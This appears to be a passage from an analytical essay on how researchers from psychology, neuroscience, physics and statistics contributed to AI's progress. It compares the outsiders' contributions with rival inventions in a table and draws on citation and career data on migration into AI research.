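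Others had already come close to temporal-difference learning. Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM, published in 1959, adjusted its score for a position towards the score it gave positions a few moves later. Ian Witten published a related rule for control problems in 1977. AI researchers would probably have developed the method without the psychologists, though perhaps without such a clear account of why it works.

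The best-known link to the brain came afterwards. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal the difference between expected and actual reward, much as the rule does. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) says that insights into animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. That is fair for behaviour, but a second group led by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, acknowledged in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) that Sutton and Barto had formalised the dopamine signal independently.

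### Psychologists and the return of neural networks

To train a network with several layers, a program has to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. *Backpropagation* does this by starting at the output and working backwards with the chain rule of calculus. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) credits it to the computer scientist Paul Werbos and notes that it had no direct basis in neuroscience. Werbos proposed it in a 1974 thesis. A Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, had published the underlying method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors. Yann LeCun published a version in Paris in 1985.

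Few people in AI noticed backpropagation until psychologists adopted it. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland led the Parallel Distributed Processing group, which began in San Diego and tried to explain human thought with networks of simple units. Geoffrey Hinton, another member, had studied experimental psychology before taking a doctorate in AI. The US Navy's research office and a private foundation supported the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams that made backpropagation famous.

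According to Hassabis and colleagues, this group was the first to see what backpropagation meant for the study of intelligence. Its members also represented words and sentences as lists of numbers, as modern language models do. Most AI researchers at the time were writing explicit rules. Zador, a graduate student then, told the podcaster Paul Middlebrooks that people working on neural networks would have called their subject the opposite of AI (Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*).

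The psychologists were therefore not needed to invent backpropagation, but they may have been needed to get people to use it. They had a reason to care about networks that AI's own researchers lacked, since a network that made the same mistakes as a child learning verbs interested them even if it was useless as a product. This is probably the best example in AI's history of outsiders speeding the field up, but it is unclear by how much, since engineers such as LeCun were also interested and might have revived the subject later with fewer people.

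Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds groups of scientists from different disciplines, started a programme on neural computation under Hinton. It brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others, including neuroscientists, and paid for meetings and research that ordinary AI funders had little interest in.

People often credit the programme with keeping neural network research alive. Its best-known early result, which Hinton and two colleagues published in 2006, was a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. Researchers later found that they could usually skip this step if they had more data and made a few technical changes. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland, who were outside the Canadian programme, trained deep convolutional networks on graphics chips and won image-recognition contests in 2011,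 a year before AlexNet. So the breakthrough in image recognition would probably have come within a year or two even without the Canadian money. Like the émigré chemists of the 1930s, who had most of their effect through other people, the programme may have mattered more for the students its members trained, who were ready when companies wanted to hire.

### Statistical methods from IBM, Moscow and Berkeley

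Frederick Jelinek, who took over IBM's speech research in 1972, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that a noisy line had garbled. In the late 1980s the same group applied the idea to translation. To translate a French sentence F, a program looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(E) × P(F | E),

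where P(E) is how likely the sentence is in English, and P(F | E) is how likely someone translating it would produce F. Suppose "I have hunger" has a probability of one in a billion and "I am hungry" one in ten million. Even if "j'ai faim" is three times as likely a translation of the first, the second wins by a factor of 33.

James Baker applied similar statistics to speech at Carnegie Mellon in the same years, so speech recognition did not depend on Jelinek's move into the field. The idea of using statistics for translation dates to 1949, when the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that translating was like breaking a code. IBM's researchers could test this four decades later because they had faster computers and a large electronic collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French.

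Then most of the group's leaders left. Jelinek moved to Johns Hopkins University. In 1993 Peter Brown and Robert Mercer joined the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and several colleagues followed them into finance. Their departure is a rare chance to see what AI loses when some of its best people leave the field.

IBM's translation work faded, but the group had published its models in detail just before it broke up. At a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins in 1999, other researchers rebuilt the models as free software, and in 2006 Google launched a translation service based on statistical methods. The departures may have delayed the field by up to six years, though the true delay was probably shorter because few other groups in 1993 had the text or the computers to use the models. Other researchers can keep using a published method after its inventors leave, but AI lost whatever Brown and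 Mercer would have invented next.

Vladimir Vapnik brought a theory with him from Moscow. He and Alexey Chervonenkis had asked when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. In one common form, their answer is that, with probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error in training + √{[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)]/n}.

Here n is the number of training examples, and h measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. With 100,000 examples, h at 1,000 and δ at 5 per cent, the error on new examples can be at most 25 percentage points higher than in training. If h is also 100,000, the limit is 130 points, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. The limit is also uninformative for large neural networks, which often work well anyway.

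Vapnik moved to Bell Laboratories around 1990, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and helped develop the *support vector machine*, which separates two kinds of example by the widest possible gap. The method was among the most popular in machine learning until about 2010. Leslie Valiant set out a different theory of learning at Harvard in 1984, 13 years after Vapnik and Chervonenkis published their main result in English. Other researchers soon connected the two theories.

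It is doubtful whether Vapnik's arrival brought general AI closer. Researchers from another field can do excellent work and still draw effort away from the approach that later succeeds. Support vector machines were useful, but they also gave people a good reason to give up neural networks. In 1995 Vapnik bet a colleague a dinner that in ten years nobody in their right mind would still be using neural networks like those of the time. LeCun, who worked in the same department, witnessed the bet and went on using them.

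Leo Breiman's 2001 essay on "two cultures" explained why statistics as a whole had not contributed more. He guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians began by assuming a simple equation for how their data arose. The other 2 per cent treated the process as unknown and judged a method by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman, who had spent 13 years as a consultant before joining Berkeley, thought the majority's approach kept statisticians away from interesting problems while people outside the field made rapid progress on prediction.

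Breiman's own *random forests* train hundreds of decision trees, each on a random part of the data, and combine their votes. Tin Kam Ho at Bell Laboratories had published a similar method in 1995. If Breiman was right about the profession, typical statisticians who joined AI in the 1990s would have had to unlearn much of their training first, and the few who already disagreed with their colleagues were much more useful to the field.

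### Physicists

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories in the way some magnetic materials settle into stable patterns. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and the network has an energy

E = −(sum over all pairs of w × s × s′),

where s and s′ are the states of two units and w is the weight between them. To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1), set the weight between each pair to the product of their states: −1, +1 and −1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1), the energy is 1. The middle unit then receives a total signal of −2 and flips, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −3.

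Shun-ichi Amari in Japan had published a similar network in 1972, and the physicist William Little another in 1974. Hopfield's design also has little direct use in today's AI, partly because a network of 1,000 units can recall only about 140 random patterns. Here too, an outsider's idea seems to have mattered mostly for the people it brought in. Many physicists recognised the mathematics and started working on neural networks, and Terrence Sejnowski, who had studied under Hopfield, developed a related network with Hinton.

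It isn't clear which field should get the credit. Hassabis and colleagues count Hopfield's memory network as a contribution from neuroscience, while the Nobel committee gave Hopfield and Hinton the 2024 prize in physics. If each discipline listed what it had given AI, some contributions would appear on more than one list.

*Diffusion models*, which generate pictures, have a clearer origin in physics. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed them in 2015, using the physics of systems that drift towards disorder. During training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a picture, and a network learns to undo each step. If each step replaces 2 per cent of the picture's variance with noise, less than 2 per cent of the original variance is left after 200 steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it step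 by step.

In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, arrived at nearly the same method starting from a problem in statistics. A Berkeley team showed in 2020 that the two approaches were closely related and could produce excellent images. The physicists' version came four years before Song and Ermon's, but hardly anyone used it in that time.

The physicists who mattered most were probably those who worked on *scaling laws* at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins, and Sam McCandlish, who also trained in physics, worked with colleagues to measure how a language model's prediction error falls as the model grows. In 2020 they reported that the error was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger has an error about 16 per cent lower, if neither data nor compute limits it.

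Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already reported such regularities in 2017, for translation, speech and images as well as language modelling. The physicists' paper had more influence because OpenAI could act on it. OpenAI released GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, in the same year as the paper.

Part of their advice was wrong. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that both should grow about 3.2-fold. These newcomers gave companies the confidence to spend far more on compute, but for two years they also led many companies to use it inefficiently.

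### How far ahead were the outsiders?

The table compares nine of these contributions with the closest version that someone else reached by another route.

| Contribution | How it reached AI | Someone else's version | Lead of the outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of learning, 1971 | Vapnik emigrated | Valiant, 1984 | 13 years |
| Statistical speech recognition, mid-1970s | IBM hired an information theorist | Baker, mid-1970s | None |
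| Weight sharing in vision, 1980 | An engineer borrowed from biology | Waibel, 1987 | 7 years |
| Hopfield network, 1982 | A physicist changed subject | Amari, 1972 | None |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Psychologists took it up | Werbos, 1974 | None |
| Temporal-difference learning, 1988 | A psychology graduate, with Air Force money | Witten, 1977 | None |
| Random forests, 2001 | A statistician developed them | Ho, 1995 | None |
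| Diffusion models, 2015 | Researchers borrowed from physics | Song and Ermon, 2019 | 4 years |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | OpenAI worked with physicists | Baidu, 2017 | None |

The outsiders were clearly first in only three of the nine cases, and their average lead across all nine is less than three years. Even that probably overstates the effect on AI as a whole, because weight sharing and diffusion models both needed better hardware or further work before they were much use.

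The table doesn't show that AI could have done without its neighbours, for two reasons. First, many of the people in the third column were also outsiders. Amari, for example, was an applied mathematician with an interest in the brain. The table therefore shows only that AI seldom depended on one particular outsider. Second, publishing an idea first is often less important than persuading people to work on it. Werbos had backpropagation 12 years before the psychologists did, but it changed very little until they used it.

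### How much AI owes to neuroscience

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have argued more about neuroscience's contribution to AI than about any other neighbouring field's. When Zador and colleagues circulated a draft of their 2023 paper, LeCun, Gary Marcus and researchers at DeepMind argued publicly about it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* traces their disagreement to two separate issues: how much AI has taken from neuroscience, and how much it should take in future.

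Hassabis and colleagues, who all worked at DeepMind, argue that AI has borrowed a great deal from neuroscience and continued to do so after the 1980s. One of their later examples is *dropout*, which they trace to the randomness with which neurons fire. In dropout, a program switches off a random selection of units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. But when Hinton's team described dropout at length in 2014, it compared the method with sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up sets of genes that work well together. The team may have had several inspirations, or may have thought of the comparison afterwards.

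Another example is *experience replay*, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again. DeepMind used it in a system that learned to play Atari games. Hassabis and colleagues write that experience replay came directly from theories of how the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, trains the rest of the cortex. Those theories may well have guided DeepMind, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay for robots in 1992, three years before the main paper on the brain theory.

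The most important case is *attention*, the central operation of the transformer. When a language model processes a word, attention scores the relevance of every other word and takes more information from the relevant ones. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attention draws on how the cortex concentrates on relevant inputs. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) likens it to covert attention, as when people notice something without moving their eyes.

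The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* disputes that attention in transformers resembles attention in the brain. A transformer's attention measures the relationship between every pair of words, which is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by the term. It also multiplies two sets of activity together in a way that would be awkward for neurons. Zador seemed to agree in 2024, when he told Middlebrooks that transformers were "almost a counterexample" to the successes of neuroscience in AI, and that they succeeded because they suit graphics chips so well.

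Dzmitry Bahdanau and two colleagues introduced attention into machine translation in 2014. Bahdanau later traced the idea to translation exercises at school, where the eyes move back and forth between two texts. Two other groups published similar mechanisms that year. According to *The promise of NeuroAI*, neuroscientists had discovered attention first, and computer scientists rediscovered and popularised it. If so, computer scientists did not need neuroscientists to supply the idea.

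The essay uses this example to support Sam Gershman's 2024 argument that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve, because engineers are paid to solve problems, not to explain the brain. Gershman added that algorithms designed this way often turn out to be good models of the brain. Temporal-difference learning fits this description well as a model of dopamine.

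Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on 70 years of AI research, that general methods that use more computing win in the long run. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, made some progress and then lost to programs that relied on search or learning. Sutton says modern networks keep only convolution and a few kinds of invariance from earlier ideas about vision.

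In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton criticises the habit of copying how people believe they think, which is different from studying how brains learn. The essay is therefore weaker evidence against neuroscience than people sometimes suppose. Temporal-difference learning came partly from animal experiments and is the kind of general method Sutton recommends. His argument does count against copying the brain in detail, because a larger network might have learned each added detail by itself.

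AI Impacts warned that its impression that neuroscience had minimal influence might reflect hindsight bias. Weight sharing, for example, looks obvious to anyone who has used it, so people can easily underrate those who thought of it. Relying on dates reduces this bias somewhat, because Waibel's speech network existed in 1987 however obvious it looks now.

People also often overestimate neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026) points out that people hear only about the brain-inspired ideas that worked. Suppose researchers tried 1,000 ideas from the brain and 100 from elsewhere, and 1 per cent of each succeeded. A historian would find ten successes from the brain and one from elsewhere, although both sources were equally good. This objection applies to surveys such as *The brain as a blueprint* (2025),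 which credits advances in deep learning largely to breakthroughs in neuroscience, and to similar lists of successes from physics and statistics.

The strongest case for neuroscience's influence on AI comes from its earliest contributions. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logical devices, in 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that learning changes the connections between cells, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised a machine that learned by adjusting its connections. Almost all modern AI is built on networks that learn this way. Statisticians were already fitting equations by adjusting coefficients, but it's hard to find anyone who came up with large networks of simple learning units without thinking of neurons. Without neuroscience, these networks might have arrived many years later.

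### Whether neuroscience can still speed AI up

The fact that AI borrowed heavily from neuroscience in the 1940s is weak evidence of what another hundred neuroscientists would add today. In 2023, Zador and colleagues called neuroscience an essential driver of AI, but conceded that exchange between the fields had become far less common and that AI often drew on findings decades old. They regard this as a missed opportunity, but it could also mean that AI has already taken the ideas that were easiest to use.

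"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" (2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like a real one, such as an artificial beaver building a dam. A 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues, from a National Science Foundation workshop with about seventy participants, named acting in the physical world, learning continuously, and using energy and data efficiently as three weaknesses of current AI. Many of the researchers behind these papers would benefit if funders took their advice, though Bengio and LeCun, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had less need of the money.

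The brain's advantage is easiest to measure in energy. According to the 2023 paper, training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a brain runs on about 20 watts and would take 5,700 years to use as much. Quanta Magazine notes that the comparison is disputed, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution could be counted as part of the brain's training. Still, a large saving in energy would let companies run more experiments for the same money, which would speed up research of every kind.

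It is much harder to say which features of the brain to copy. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a longer report of the same workshop, lists several that current AI lacks, including extensive feedback between layers and sparse activity, with most cells silent at any moment. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks the brain's abilities depend more on its reward functions, the built-in signals that guide what an animal learns, than on its architecture (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). If he is right, AI has mostly borrowed the wrong part. Panellists at Stanford disagreed about whether neuroscience would inspire future AI at all.

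Results from computer vision are discouraging for the idea that more brain-like systems work better, because engineers can evidently improve vision systems by making them less like the brain. For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted primate brain activity better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that this trend has stopped on three benchmarks, and that the match is sometimes getting worse as networks reach or pass human accuracy.

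Forecasts based on neuroscience have also gone wrong. Zador told Middlebrooks that until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that a language model could never be good without experience of the physical world. Researchers at DeepMind and Google who had already used such models replied that the models worked. One mistake doesn't discredit a field, but this one is relevant to the argument that AI must copy animals to advance much further, because that argument also rests on what brains seem to need. For now, neuroscientists who join AI companies may contribute more through their skill at analysing complicated systems and their knowledge of programming and statistics than through specific facts about the brain.

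## Records of papers, citations and careers

The histories of backpropagation and convolutional networks follow a few people whose ideas succeeded. Databases of papers, citations and jobs also cover the many thousands whose ideas did not, so they give a better picture of how many researchers moved, where they came from and what their old fields lost. They are much less useful for judging whether these moves sped up AI progress.

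### Which fields AI papers draw on

Researchers cite the work they build on, so the fields that AI papers cite roughly show where AI gets its ideas. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, traced these citations back to 1950 using Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly papers. Early AI papers cited philosophy, geography and art unusually often, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. Frank and colleagues also found that AI relies less and less on psychology and cognitive science.

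The decline probably exaggerates how far AI has stopped using psychology, because people stop citing the origins of a method once it is standard. Someone who uses temporal-difference learning today might cite a computer science textbook, but hardly ever the animal experiments behind the method. Researchers would still cite psychology when they first borrowed from it, though, so the decline is reasonable evidence that AI now takes few new ideas from the field. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Incomplete Bridge* that AI researchers sometimes misuse the psychology they do cite.

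Ideas don't spread easily even between AI's own branches. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) examined 573,126 citations in papers on language, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Papers in each area cited their own area 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by choosing papers at random, and every pair of areas cited each other less often than random choice would predict. Some of this is natural, since a paper on translation has little reason to cite one on recognising faces. But if language and vision researchers read each other this selectively, a neuroscientist with a useful result can't count on anyone in AI noticing it, and has a better chance of bringing it into the field by taking a job there.

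### AI spreading into other fields

Many papers about AI come from people who are not trying to improve it. Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 1970 to 2017 for 594 AI terms, such as "machine learning" and "random forest". Of the 1.09 million papers in their final collection, 48 per cent came from outside computer science, mathematics and statistics, the fields they call AI's native disciplines.

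To follow the spread over time, Gargiulo and colleagues calculated

m = sum over all disciplines of (share of AI papers) × (distance)²,

where distance is how far a discipline lies from the nearest native one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two disciplines are close if the same papers often cite both. If 60 per cent of AI papers were in native disciplines and 40 per cent in a field at a distance of 0.5, m would be 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The measure was high before 1988, when engineers, philosophers and psychologists all contributed to AI. It then fell until 2010 and has risen since.

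The rise since 2010 mostly reflects other fields using AI, as when a medical researcher trains a standard network to read scans, rather than an influx of outsiders into AI research. Gargiulo and colleagues found that people who publish only in AI's native disciplines rarely write papers with people who apply AI elsewhere. A small group of researchers, many of them in engineering or mathematical biology, connects the two.

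The same measure also misses some of the most important inflows. It counts statistics as a native discipline, so a statistician like Breiman could move into machine learning without changing m. Judging by m, AI was turning inward between 1988 and 2010, although statistical methods were transforming speech recognition and translation in those years.

Grant records have a similar weakness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has searched for AI terms in the descriptions of projects that the NIH and the National Science Foundation funded. A health grant that mentions machine learning may pay for better AI, but it more likely pays for medical research that uses existing AI, so adding up such grants would exaggerate how much new money AI research receives.

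Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, found AI terms in about 26,000 of 856,000 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2019, or 3 per cent, though the yearly share reached 10 per cent by the end of the period. Trained neuroscientists usually wrote only a few of these papers each, while people who had trained in technical subjects and then moved into neuroscience wrote many more. As a group, these authors became increasingly isolated from other neuroscientists. The migration in this study ran from technical subjects into neuroscience, so it is not evidence that neuroscientists were moving into AI.

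Some apparent newcomers have only changed how they describe their work. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden write in *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture* that many academics in the social and behavioural sciences have rebranded themselves as AI researchers. A psychologist's research on how people talk to chatbots may be valuable, but it does little to make the chatbots more capable.

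### From universities to companies

Job records avoid some of these problems because they still cover people who have stopped publishing. Akcigit and colleagues matched authors to US employment data and counted about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–10 and about 18,000 in 2011–21. The number grew by roughly 9 per cent a year, not far from the 11 per cent that Davidson assumed for AI researchers in general. Foreign-born researchers made up about 60 per cent of the increase, and the numbers born in China and India grew especially fast. Counts of people changing discipline miss this inflow from immigration.

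Higher pay helped to draw people out of universities. The top 1 per cent of AI researchers in universities earned $392,000 in 2021, adjusted for inflation, about a fifth of what the top 1 per cent in industry earned. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22 per cent in real terms over two decades, though part of the fall may come from a growing share of doctoral students and part-time teachers. The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent, and about 70 per cent of those who moved were still in industry five years later. Researchers who moved to industry saw their earnings rise by 63 per cent relative to AI researchers who moved between universities, compared with 23 per cent for scientists in general.

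These figures cover moves between employers, not between disciplines. Akcigit and colleagues classify people as AI researchers if they have published more in AI or a closely related subject than in any other field. Kaplan, who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws, would probably count as a physicist, so the data could leave out some of the most influential newcomers. The data also end in 2021, before Tsimerman left number theory for OpenAI and before Google and Anthropic hired leading economists. Those hires show that companies can now recruit the best people in other fields, but nobody has published a comparable count of how many have moved.

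New computer science PhDs have become less likely to take tenure-track jobs and more likely to join large technology companies. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) linked the conference papers of 150,000 computer science researchers to their online career profiles. Among those who finished doctorates in 2005, 26 per cent had a tenure-track university job three years later and 5 per cent worked at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 15 and 11 per cent.

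People with AI papers were especially likely to join these companies. Their papers may have helped them get hired, or people who wanted company jobs may have chosen to work on AI. To separate the two explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues studied ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. Among those who had not been working at one of the six companies, they compared people whose papers were accepted with people whose papers were rejected.

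Accepted authors had better reviews and differed in other ways, such as being more likely to have a doctorate. The comparison therefore gave each rejected author a weight of

p / (1 − p),

where p is the estimated chance that someone with the same reviews, education and career history would be accepted. A rejected author with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance gets a weight of 4, and one with a 20 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted group of rejected authors then resembled the accepted ones, though its papers still scored slightly lower on average (6.16 against 6.54 out of 10).

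Having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years. The effect was almost entirely on men. Women whose papers were accepted became more likely to get tenure-track university jobs instead.

A single decision by a conference committee can change where someone works, so a student of databases or networks who could write an AI paper has a strong financial reason to write one. These rewards attract people to AI whether or not their work would be most useful there.

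### What the public record loses

When researchers join companies, they publish fewer papers both in AI and in other areas of computer science. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to the six companies with others who moved to tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the company researchers' output had fallen by 57 per cent relative to the tenure-track group's, with AI papers down by 46 per cent and papers in the rest of computer science down by 65 per cent. Across the profession, the loss is about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other papers a year, so almost two-thirds of it is outside AI.

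These totals are rough because the comparison relies on people who chose different careers, unlike the one between accepted and rejected authors. Researchers who hoped to join a company may have published an unusual amount beforehand, which would make the fall look too large. But the fall would look too small if their output would have kept growing at a university, as it might have.

A drop in AI papers is also weak evidence that AI progress has slowed. A company that keeps a better training method secret still benefits from it, though other researchers may have to spend time rediscovering it. Movers also became more likely to publish heavily cited AI papers, even as their total output fell. They became less likely to publish heavily cited work in the rest of computer science, which looks more like a real loss.

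The loss could eventually hurt AI too, because AI depends on chips, networks and software, and some of the people who would have improved these now work on models. Miserocchi and colleagues also cite work showing that students founded fewer start-ups after companies hired away AI professors. Doctoral students in Germany suffered similarly after the dismissals of the 1930s.

Companies also pay for research at universities, but much of the published literature still depends on public money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the acknowledgements of about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 10 per cent acknowledged company money and 51 per cent acknowledged public or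 non-profit money. The 10 per cent is a minimum, because company employees seldom thank their employer for their salary.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. Companies may simply fund the best groups. Company-funded papers also cite recent work and other company-funded papers more than the rest do. Frank had already reported, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, that company laboratories were overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research. If most researchers follow a few companies, a newcomer with an unusual idea could find it harder to get attention.

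### More researchers, narrower attention

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that adding researchers can make a field less inventive if they all crowd into the same work. They studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and followed 3.7 million authors as they changed topics.

Lu and colleagues sorted papers into AI, systems (which includes networks, databases and security) and theory, and labelled each author every year by the field where most of their papers fell. They counted a move whenever an author's label changed from one active year to the next. Of the 918,862 moves, 54 per cent ended in AI. If people had switched back and forth at random, about as many would have left AI as joined it, so at most half of the moves could have ended there. The figures imply at least 70,000 more moves into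 AI than out of it over the 36 years.

All of these moves took place within computer science, and many were small. Someone who wrote about wireless networks one year and film recommendations the next would count as moving into AI, a category that includes work on QR codes and on recognising banknotes. A physicist who joined an AI laboratory would not count as moving, so the study provides little evidence about inflows from neighbouring fields.

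Lu and colleagues describe the researchers who moved into AI as mid-career, because the chance of moving peaked at an "age" of 31.8. But their supplement defines age as years since a researcher's first paper, so researchers at the peak would be in their fifties. If that definition is right, AI attracted many senior researchers despite the pivot penalty.

To measure how widely researchers spread their attention, the study took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year. Economists use the same number to measure inequality of income. Here it is

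G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1)/n,

where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of papers that use each word, from the rarest word to the commonest, and the total is their sum. If four words appear in ten papers each, G is 0. If three of them appear in one paper each and the fourth in 37, G is 0.675.

After the transformer appeared in 2017, research attention became more concentrated and citations became more unequal. AI also took a larger share of computer science, and conference reviewers reported less confidence in their own judgements.

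| Measure | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of words (Gini) | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Inequality of citations (Gini) | 0.60 | 0.69 at its peak |
| AI's share of computer science papers | 40% | Over 55% |
| Reviewers' confidence, out of 5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Inequality in word use hardly changed during the growth of the web or after AlexNet, but it began rising in 2017. Chatbots may account for some of the later increase, because many researchers now write with them and they favour certain words, although the rise began five years before ChatGPT.

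Greater concentration on AI doesn't necessarily leave fewer people working on everything else. When AI's share of computer science papers rises from 40 to 55 per cent, the share of other subjects falls from 60 to 45 per cent. But if the total number of papers also grew by half, those subjects would still publish about an eighth more than before. Lu and colleagues show that unfashionable subjects have shrunk relative to AI, but future discoveries may depend on whether enough people still work on them.

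The fall in reviewers' confidence suggests one way a large inflow could slow a field. Newcomers have to judge papers they only partly understand, and the organisers of a conference with thousands of submissions struggle to find the right expert for each. Reviewers could then reject good ideas by mistake. Lu and colleagues drew on 73,089 reviews, but all those from before 2021 came from ICLR, while the later ones came from dozens of conferences and workshops, so some of the fall may come from the changing mix of venues.

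They write that acceptance is increasingly like a coin flip, but luck played a large part long before most of the newcomers arrived. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, in a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, a second set of reviewers rejected 60 per cent of the papers that the first set had accepted.

Several conferences have responded to the large number of papers by making people who submit more also review more. Lu and colleagues used a simulation to show how this could backfire. In it, five scientists with similar tastes submit about 20 papers each per round, and 95 others submit about two each. If a scientist's chance of being a reviewer doesn't depend on submissions, the five make up 5 per cent of reviewers. If that chance rises steeply with submissions, they make up about a third, and the accepted papers gradually come to match their tastes.

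The result follows largely from the assumptions, since the simulation penalises a paper 7.5 times as much for a mismatch with a reviewer's taste as for an equal departure from its author's expertise. Lu and colleagues present the simulation only as proof that the problem could occur. It is still a fair warning that a field can respond to an influx in ways that make it harder for newcomers to change anything.

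### Counting ideas

Lu and colleagues' boldest claim is that breakthroughs use up the supply of ideas from which later breakthroughs could come. To test it, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. It then counts as an active idea until it falls short of that standard for three years in a row, and it can become active again later.

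The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, then declined each time. AI had more new ideas and fewer dead ones than the rest of computer science, and its lead grew with each wave. Outside AI, the rate of new ideas fell below its level from before 2012. The movement of so many people into AI could have contributed to this fall, but there is no way to tell how many new ideas the other areas would have had without the boom.

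New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. The word "attention" appeared in many abstracts before the transformer was introduced in 2017, so one of that year's most important ideas would not have counted as new. A new brand name for an old method would count if enough people used it. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they used phrases instead of single nouns, which would pick up a term like "self-attention". Even then, a trivial new phrase counts as much as a discovery that changes the whole field.

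For the number of active ideas, they borrowed a curve that ecologists use for animal populations:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

The number starts near n₀, rises fastest in year t₀ and levels off at n₀ + K. The constant r sets how quickly it rises. In the model, the number can also fall further below this curve by a fixed percentage each year after a certain year. At 5 per cent, for example, it would be about 14 per cent below the curve after three years.

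Lu and colleagues report that each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but that the number later fell below that ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They also see signs of a drop since large language models took off in 2022, but say it is too early to be sure.

Each curve has six adjustable parameters, including the year the decline starts and its speed, but the period from AlexNet to the transformer (2012 to 2017) has only about six yearly figures. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six points, so the data give little support to the estimated drop after AlexNet or to the claim that the next drop was steeper.

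Missing papers may also explain part of the latest decline. The data come from a snapshot taken in December 2025, and databases often take months to add new papers. A noun has to appear in ten papers in 2025 to count as established in 2024, so missing papers would reduce the number of recent nouns that qualify.

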